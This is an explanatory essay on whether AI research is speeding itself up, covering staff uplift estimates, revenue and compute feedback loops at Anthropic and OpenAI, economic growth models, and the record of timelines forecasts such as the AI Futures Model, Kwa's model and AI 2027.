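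Greenblatt's formula gives a rough check on whether the staff polls agree with METR's assessment. A 12-fold uplift for everyone would make research 3.9 times as fast, which is above METR's range. METR's central estimates imply that AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by about 1.6, which requires a researcher uplift of only about 2.4-fold. If the formula applies to algorithms alone, AI would have to make efficiency grow about 2.2 times as fast to have the same effect on the index, which takes a 4-fold uplift. Both uplifts are plausible given the surveys and Kwa's calculation, and both are far below 12-fold. The polls may have reached mostly enthusiastic users, or people may have counted new tasks that add little to research.

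When one AI developer speeds up, the highest score in the field may not rise any faster until that developer takes the lead. Suppose a developer that has been gaining 10 index points a year speeds up to 19, while a rival 5 points ahead continues at 10. The highest score keeps rising by 10 points a year for almost seven months, until the faster developer overtakes its rival. It then rises by 19 points a year, which could make the acceleration look widespread even though only one company has sped up.

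How much other developers speed up depends on whether they can copy the leader's methods or get similar help from their own AI. Customers of a leading company can use its released models for their research, but Anthropic has not released its newest models or the details of its speedup. Google DeepMind's steady index suggests that by October 2026 the acceleration had not reached every leading developer. Even at Anthropic, a doubled pace doesn't prove that progress is sustaining its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate is that this would require each extra ECI point to raise total research effort by about 15%. The public evidence is too imprecise to show whether it does.

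## Does money earned from AI speed up further progress?

In the economic feedback loop, AI developers sell firms the use of their models and spend much of the revenue on compute and data, which help them build better models to sell. The loop can loosen some of the limits on AI research done by AI, since a company short of chips for experiments can buy more if its sales are growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop can run through the output of the whole economy or through the revenue of a single developer. A developer's revenue can multiply while national output hardly changes, so the loop through a developer's revenue could speed up AI long before any effect shows in economic statistics.

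Slow adoption weakens the loop because firms pay only for what they can use. Suppose a new model could save an insurer $10 million a year after a reorganisation, but only $500,000 a year while its clerks use it to draft letters. Until it reorganises, the insurer won't pay more than $500,000 a year, so the developer earns much less to spend on its next model than it could if the insurer had reorganised. Investors can cover the gap, but only while they believe that firms will catch up and revenue will rise.

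Using AI also produces data, and *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models how this data speeds up further automation. In one of its examples, the economy has a core of sectors that benefit greatly from one another's data and a periphery that benefits less. The core automates first, and stronger data-sharing within it can delay the start of automation in the periphery. If this holds in practice, heavy use of AI by software companies would do little to improve AI for hospitals.

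### How weak loops add up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how several feedback loops together can make growth speed up. In the model, progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the combined strength of these technological and economic loops exceeds the drag from ideas getting harder to find, so no single loop has to be strong enough alone.

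A simplified version with two sectors, software and hardware, shows how this works. The amount of work AI can do is the efficiency of its software multiplied by the computing power of its chips. Suppose AI does all software research and a share *f* of hardware research, while a fixed number of people do the rest. If AI can do 1% more work, software eventually improves by *r*_S% and hardware by *f* × *r*_H%, where *r* is each technology's return to research. Both improvements let AI do more work again, so progress accelerates on its own if

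*r*_S + *f* *r*_H > 1

We assume that *r*_S is 0.8, which is too low for software alone to sustain acceleration, and that *r*_H is 7, Davidson's earlier estimate for computing hardware. The economic loop adds a third term, the percentage by which the stock of chips eventually grows when AI does 1% more work and earns more from it. The table shows the strength of each loop in five cases.

| Case | Software | Hardware | Economic | Total |
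|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does only software research | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| AI also does 2% of hardware research | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.94 |
| AI's earnings also pay for more chips | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| The same, but slow adoption halves the economic loop | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| AI does 5% of hardware research, with no economic loop | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.15 |

In this example, slow adoption by firms is enough to turn a lasting acceleration into one that fades. Hardware also matters, as the table shows, because past returns to hardware research have been so high that automating a small part of it could push the total above 1. Those returns may fall, however, as chips approach physical limits.

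A feedback loop can be strong but still slow, because new chip designs have to pass through factories that take years to build, and data centres also take time. Tadepalli therefore holds the stock of chips fixed, arguing that it is unlikely to be part of the feedback over the short periods in which people expect an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

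Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation of the wider economy based on trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, with 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. In such models a singularity means infinite output, which is impossible in a real economy, so the result is better read as very fast growth until something else limits it. The six years are counted from full automation of software research, which no company has reached.

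### Revenue and costs at Anthropic and OpenAI

In spring 2026 Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Most of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about 10-fold a year while OpenAI grew 3- to 4-fold. Todd wrote that the next few months would show whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it could no longer grow by taking customers from OpenAI.

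Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17 billion, after rising 144% in the second quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million, but without them growth would still have been only about 52%. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Together, the two companies' revenue was growing about 4.7-fold a year, the same rate as the leading developers' in 2025. One quarter is a short period, but revenue growth no longer appears to be accelerating.

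Most of Anthropic's growth came from customers it already had. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue rose about 13-fold over twelve months, so if the retention figure covers all customers, existing ones brought in about 70% of the total. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year also rose, from 950 to 11,900. In the same year, the share of American firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau, rose only from about 17% to 25%. Revenue can therefore grow strongly even when adoption is modest, because a fairly small number of heavy users can pay for a great deal of compute.

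The table compares sales with operating costs, which include most spending on compute. The 2025 figures come from The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), the nine-month figures from CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), and OpenAI's losses from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI's costs are its revenue plus its operating loss.

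| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs covered by sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.7 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | About $6.7 billion | About $16.8 billion | 40% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $20.9 billion | 48% |

In the third quarter, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales covered about 70% of their combined costs, and almost all of the shortfall was OpenAI's. Their revenues are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026).

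Investors have given Anthropic far more than it has needed so far. By the end of September it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, mostly as a reserve for compute it has promised to buy. The developers' accounts leave out much of the investment behind AI, because cloud companies often own the equipment. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. When Anthropic rents computing power from a company such as Microsoft, that company has paid for the equipment in advance and bears part of the risk.

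### How strong is the developers' loop?

Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to include money. Acceleration now sustains itself if the strengths of three feedback loops add up to more than 1. In the first loop, AI helps with research. In the other two, revenue buys compute for training and compute for research. They do not estimate the strength of the two revenue loops, which would require several elasticities that nobody has measured well.

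The figures above allow a rough calculation. If better models caused all of the 4.7-fold revenue growth in 2025, and the best ECI score rose by 15 points, each point raised revenue by about 10% (ln 4.7 / 15). In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, multiplying compute by 2.7 adds 6.5 ECI points. The calculation below also assumes that compute purchases grow in proportion to revenue, that the return to research is 1, and that people account for a third of research effort and compute for the rest.

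| Loop | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps with research | 0.03 × 6.5 | 0.2 |
| Revenue buys compute for training | 0.10 × 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Revenue buys compute for research | 0.10 × 6.5 × ⅔ | 0.4 |
| Total | | 1.3 |

The total is above 1, mostly because of money earned from AI, but this assumes that better models caused all the revenue growth. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, as firms learned to use the models they had. If better models caused only half of the growth, the total falls to about 0.75. The total equals 1 if they caused roughly three-quarters, but nobody knows the true share. Slow adoption would lower that share, since a better model would then bring in less new revenue.

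The calculation also assumes that more money buys proportionately more compute, but prices rise when every developer wants chips at once. Todd notes that the price of renting compute used to fall by about 30% a year but then rose by 30% in four months. Doubling spending buys 2.9 times as much compute if the price has fallen by 30%, but only 1.5 times as much if it has risen by 30%. Anthropic also paid higher prices in the third quarter, when it spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. For every dollar it spent on compute, it earned less than 70 cents at the end of 2025, $2.08 in the second quarter and about $1.70 in the third.

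### Finance, power and local opposition

Developers have to order compute years before they know what they will earn from it. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. According to CNN Chile, $447.5 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, an average of about $105 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Tully found that the company cannot cancel about 70% of its infrastructure contracts by value, so it would have to pay for these even if customers stopped buying. Its revenue could fall, because two customers supplied nearly a quarter of it in 2025 and, The Korea Times reports, many of its largest customers have no long-term contract.

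OpenAI depends more directly on investors. The $11 billion it raised in November (Sostav, *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, 2026) was about as much as it had lost in the previous quarter. Investors' confidence can also change quickly. In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, which Reuters attributed to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. A lasting fall in share prices would weaken the loop even if the technology kept improving, because developers could no longer spend so far ahead of their sales.

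Electricity could limit the loop even if finance did not. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If each year's chips did 1.4 times as much computing per unit of electricity as the previous year's, power demand would still grow 2.4-fold a year, or 13-fold in three years. Power stations and grid connections usually take longer to build than software companies take to double their sales. Residents can also block or delay a data centre, whatever the developer is willing to pay. Landymore's article in Futurism described voters' "overwhelming rebuke" to data centres, to which OpenAI responded by vowing to build more.

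Even with enough power and willing investors, AI spending cannot grow faster than the world economy for long. In the third quarter, Anthropic's and OpenAI's costs were equivalent to about $154 billion a year. The whole industry spends more, but the total depends on which data centres, chips and staff count as AI. The table therefore starts from three levels of yearly spending and shows how far each is from 10% of world output. It assumes that world output stays at about $120 trillion a year.

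| Yearly AI spending now | Doublings to reach 10% of world output | Years if spending doubles every year | Years if it triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $154 billion (Anthropic and OpenAI only) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| $500 billion | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| $1 trillion | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

The two companies' spending on compute has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year. Even from the lowest starting point, tripling every year would bring it to a tenth of world output by about 2030. After a few more years, AI spending could keep growing quickly only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

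### Three views of national growth

Economists disagree about how much AI will raise economic growth. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) reports that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next few years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. For example, if AI affected 5% of tasks by value and cut their cost by 15%, productivity would rise by about 0.75% in total, or less than 0.1 points a year over a decade.

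An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add about $120 billion to world output in the first year, less than Anthropic and OpenAI now spend in a year. After a decade, the gain would exceed $1 trillion a year, still a small fraction of $12 trillion, which is 10% of world output. If Acemoglu is right, investors would have to stop increasing their spending long before it reached that level.

Charles Jones and Chris Tonetti expect larger gains in the long run but think hard tasks will delay them. Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) presents their model, in which "weak links" hold back the whole economy. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority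 of such tasks.

The pace of automation therefore matters more than how well AI does the tasks it has already taken over. Under the bottleneck rule, halving the share of work that still needs people doubles the limit on output. The limit rises by 3.5% a year if that share halves every 20 years, and by 41% a year if it halves every two.

Epoch AI's GATE model is at the opposite extreme from Acemoglu's. Investment pays for compute, compute lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Harford reports that Epoch AI thinks growth could exceed 20% a year once certain preconditions are met, which would double output in less than four years. Machines normally become less useful as their number grows, because there are too few people to work with them. Growth could be this fast because that limit disappears if machines can do nearly all the work, including building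 more machines. Suppose machines produce half their own value each year, half of that output goes into building more machines, and 5% of machines wear out. The number of machines and their output then grow by 20% a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023) likewise conclude in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if research were not automated.

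The three views differ mainly over how quickly the share of work that needs people will fall. They don't strictly contradict each other, since Acemoglu's figure covers the next few years and Epoch AI's applies only after most tasks are automated. So far the evidence is closer to Acemoglu's figure. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported productivity gains that work out at about 0.1 points a year, though they expected nearly 0.5 points a year over the next three years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough, so their result and the weak-links view both depend on the speed of automation, which is unknown.

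## What do forecasts built on these models predict, and how have they fared?

The best-known forecasts that give dates predict how quickly AI will take over AI research. They estimate when AI will reach a chosen milestone by combining a trend in capability, projections of compute and staff, and a model of how AI progress compounds.

Most of these forecasts are based on Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes. Davidson used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the effective compute needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can. He divided research on software and hardware into many tasks, and estimated how much more effective compute AI needs to automate all of them than to automate 20%. Each newly automated task adds to research effort, which raises effective compute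 and lets AI automate more tasks. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures the model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The stages of the AI Futures Model

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project based their model on a benchmark trend instead of the comparison with the brain. The first stage of their model ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using it. The original version extends the trend in METR's 80% time horizon to the length at which the forecaster judges AI could do all of the company's coding.

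The model then adjusts this trend for slower growth in compute and staff, which delays the Automated Coder, and for AI's own help with research, which brings it forward. The forecasters also expect each doubling of the horizon to require less progress than the one before. They reason that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite.

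Automated coding speeds up experiments, but someone still has to choose them, and the company has limited compute to run them. The second stage therefore estimates how quickly AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. It ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research without people.

In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, or until progress fades and depends on getting more compute. Progress can accelerate through taste alone if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings from December 2025, taste improves too slowly for this, and each doubling of AI's uplift to research takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling took six months, the fifth would take about a year. But the doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% of them each doubling took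 at most about 70% as long as the last. At 70%, if the first doubling again took six months, the fifth would take about six weeks.

Compute keeps growing in the model, so a fast takeoff doesn't depend on research taste alone. After adjusting for factors outside the model, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within one year and a 60% chance within three years.

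### Current dates and what moves them

The table shows the forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder. The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the latest ones from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
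| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | Slightly earlier than in April |

Readers' comments on the AI Futures Project's August post quote more exact dates from Kokotajlo's forecast page. His median forecast for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is November 2028. For the Automated Coder, the version of the model based on coding uplift gives October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, puts the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government-imposed slowdown would not show that they were wrong.

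The forecast dates depend most on the shape of the time-horizon trend. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that assuming a plain exponential trend would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, even an exponential trend gave 2030. The required horizon matters less. In April he cut it from three years of human work to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month rate.

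The August update added two methods that don't use time horizons. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown 10-fold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of a programmer's output that AI adds, grows exponentially. If *U* is uplift today, *U*\* is the uplift of an Automated Coder and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

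*d* × log₂((*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The table shows what the formula gives from August 2026 when one estimate changes at a time.

| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
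| The Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The full model gives an earlier date than the formula because its doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more coding. The dates depend less on today's uplift than one might expect, but little evidence supports the doubling time. The AI Futures Project starts from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median for heavy users and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the rise may come from comparing different groups.

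### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa built one with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). If *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, then

d*A*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* *C*^*ζ* *A*^(1−*β*)

By the bottleneck rule, each person counts as ten when AI can do 90% of the tasks. AI's share grows with effective compute, *CA*:

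*f*/(1 − *f*) = (*CA*/*H*)^*v*

where *H* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how readily better AI turns into more automation.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. The date depends most on *v* and on *β*, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For a rough illustration of why *v* matters, suppose AI could do a third of the tasks in January 2026, within Kwa's range of 25 to 50%. Effective compute was then growing 13-fold a year (2.6-fold from compute and 5-fold from efficiency). The table shows when automation would reach 99% if that rate continued, at the low end, middle and high end of Kwa's range for 1/*v*.

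| 1/*v* | Necessary growth in effective compute | Year of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,800-fold | 2029 |
| 2.85 | 3.5 million-fold | 2031 |
| 4.2 | 4.4 billion-fold | 2034 |

In the full model, automation speeds up research, but compute growth slows after 2029 and ideas get harder to find. Setting 1/*v* to about 3.6 moves the predicted date to 2036, while setting *β* to 0.9, near the top of its range, gives 2034. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

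Automating 99% of research would multiply research output only about 2.5-fold, rather than 100-fold, for a given amount of compute, because Kwa's ranges imply that *α* is about 0.2 and 100^0.2 is 2.5. Research output still grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations, with more of the increase coming from compute than from labour. The forecast therefore depends heavily on continued investment in chips.

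Kwa made several cautious modelling choices: AI never automates every task, extra work on one task can't replace work on another, and superhuman research taste is left out. But Kwa also assumed that enough compute could make up for any shortage of labour, which favours earlier dates.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, instead of building a model. Each estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

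If effective compute grew 12-fold a year in the earlier period, this threefold acceleration would require it to grow about 1,700-fold (12³) a year. Both groups thought that training compute was unlikely to accelerate that much and that improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to do so.

The two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%, when they assumed that AI would beat human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. They still disagreed about the consequences: the experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

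Evidence from 2026 makes some acceleration more credible but doesn't show whether the forecast is right. The best ECI score has risen about 1.9 times as fast since April 2024 as before, and METR found a similar speedup at Anthropic since October 2025. It is unclear whether the two speedups multiply. If Anthropic had already matched the field's faster pace before October 2025, it would now be improving about 3.5 times as fast as the field did before April 2024. If Anthropic had kept to the older pace until then, as nostalgebraist's comparison suggests, the figure would be closer to 2. The forecasters also used a different measure from the ECI, based on an expert panel's judgement of models' economic value.

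Time is also short, because the last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027. No one has shown AI beating researchers on a varied set of month-long projects. The best model does beat the experts on TasteVal, but each run gets only 40 hours of computing.

Experts expected slower progress than superforecasters in a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could already complete software tasks of about four hours at that success rate. That is about one doubling short of eight hours, so both dates look too late if the recent trend holds.

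### The record of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes a fictional leading company that automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Lifland's own median forecast was later, with a superhuman coder arriving in 2030.

The scenario and the model behind it contain enough figures to check against outcomes. The predictions and 2025 outcomes in the table are from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and the 2026 outcomes are from the revenue, time-horizon and uplift evidence in earlier sections.

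| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2026 | $55 billion | $68 billion (Anthropic, third quarter) |
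| Uplift to AI software research, end of 2026 | 1.9 | About 1.6 at Anthropic, implied by METR's estimates |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About three working weeks | About four hours (spring 2026) |

Revenue beat the scenario's prediction in both years, which is one reason to think progress is ahead of the scenario. Early in 2026, the 80% time horizon was also growing 4% faster than in a central version of the original model. The scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", fits the sudden popularity of coding agents. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an early review, put events only about a month behind the mid-2025 predictions.

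Other evidence counts against *AI 2027*. Naam compared its forecast with AI's success rates on companies' own research tasks and found the forecast more than a hundredfold too high. Reaching a three-week horizon by the end of 2026 would also have required about five doublings in the nine months after Mythos Preview, or one every 1.8 months, while METR's fastest published trend is one every three months. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project found no sign of this.

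Sales and benchmark scores can be ahead of the scenario's schedule while AI's contribution to research is behind it, so the two readings partly measure different things. How much AI speeds up AI research is the better test, because the scenario's rapid takeoff in 2027 depends on it. By that measure, progress appears somewhat behind schedule, but the estimate is too uncertain to show by how much.

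In February 2026, the forecasters estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. In August, they put it at 70 to 90%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because in August they dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had fallen short. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. *AI 2027* describes fairly ordinary progress until coding is automated and explosive progress afterward, so a good record for 2025 and 2026 supports the first part of the scenario much more than the second.

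### Firms' forecasts of their own adoption

Forecasts of how AI spreads across firms have had an easier test. In the Census Bureau's supplement of November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of American firms used AI, and firms' stated plans implied that 22% would within six months. The bureau's regular survey found 21.7% in late June 2026, very close to the forecast.

This is a good result, but it doesn't show that firms know much more about their future use than an outsider could guess. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and the same speed as in the year to September 2025 would have predicted a rise in adoption from 18% to 22.5% over the same six months. The total can also be correct despite many individual errors, if about as many firms adopted without planning to as planned to adopt and didn't.

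Six months is also too short to show where adoption will level off, and the deadline for the GREDEG forecast that half of organisations will use AI by 2029 is about three years away.

### Weaknesses the forecasts share

The AI forecasts extend trends far beyond the measured range. METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, while Kokotajlo's requirement for the Automated Coder is a year of work. Assuming 2,000 working hours a year, a year is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or about seven more doublings. Kwa's model also extrapolates, using a guess about how AI automates the first third or half of research to predict how it will automate the last few percent. Kwa considers testing the model on older data impractical because AI automated so little research before 2025.

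Forecasters set many of their inputs by judgement. Kwa describes his ranges as educated guesses, and the AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters are based on data. Changes to the project's model have moved its dates more than new evidence has. Between April and December 2025, the date the model gives for a superhuman coder at median settings moved five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before that point, because the forecasters fixed a bug and accounted for diminishing returns, which they had overlooked. Forecasting slower growth in compute and staff, modelling the compute that experiments need, and revising parameters each added one year.

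Agreement between the forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw on the same few trends. The AI Futures Project was encouraged that its methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. But all three use the same projection of compute and staff, which the forecasters had not updated since December 2025, and the same people chose the settings. They admit they may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their views, and Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his settings. Kwa took some of his ranges from other forecasting models, so his date isn't an independent check either.

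A change in one shared trend could therefore make all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought benchmark growth had recently sped up probably because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which they couldn't keep doing at the same pace. He expected growth to slow within a year or two. By April 2026 the time horizon was still growing quickly, and he moved his forecast earlier. If growth does slow, the dates based on time horizons would move later, and those based on uplift and revenue probably would too, since both depend on how fast AI improves.
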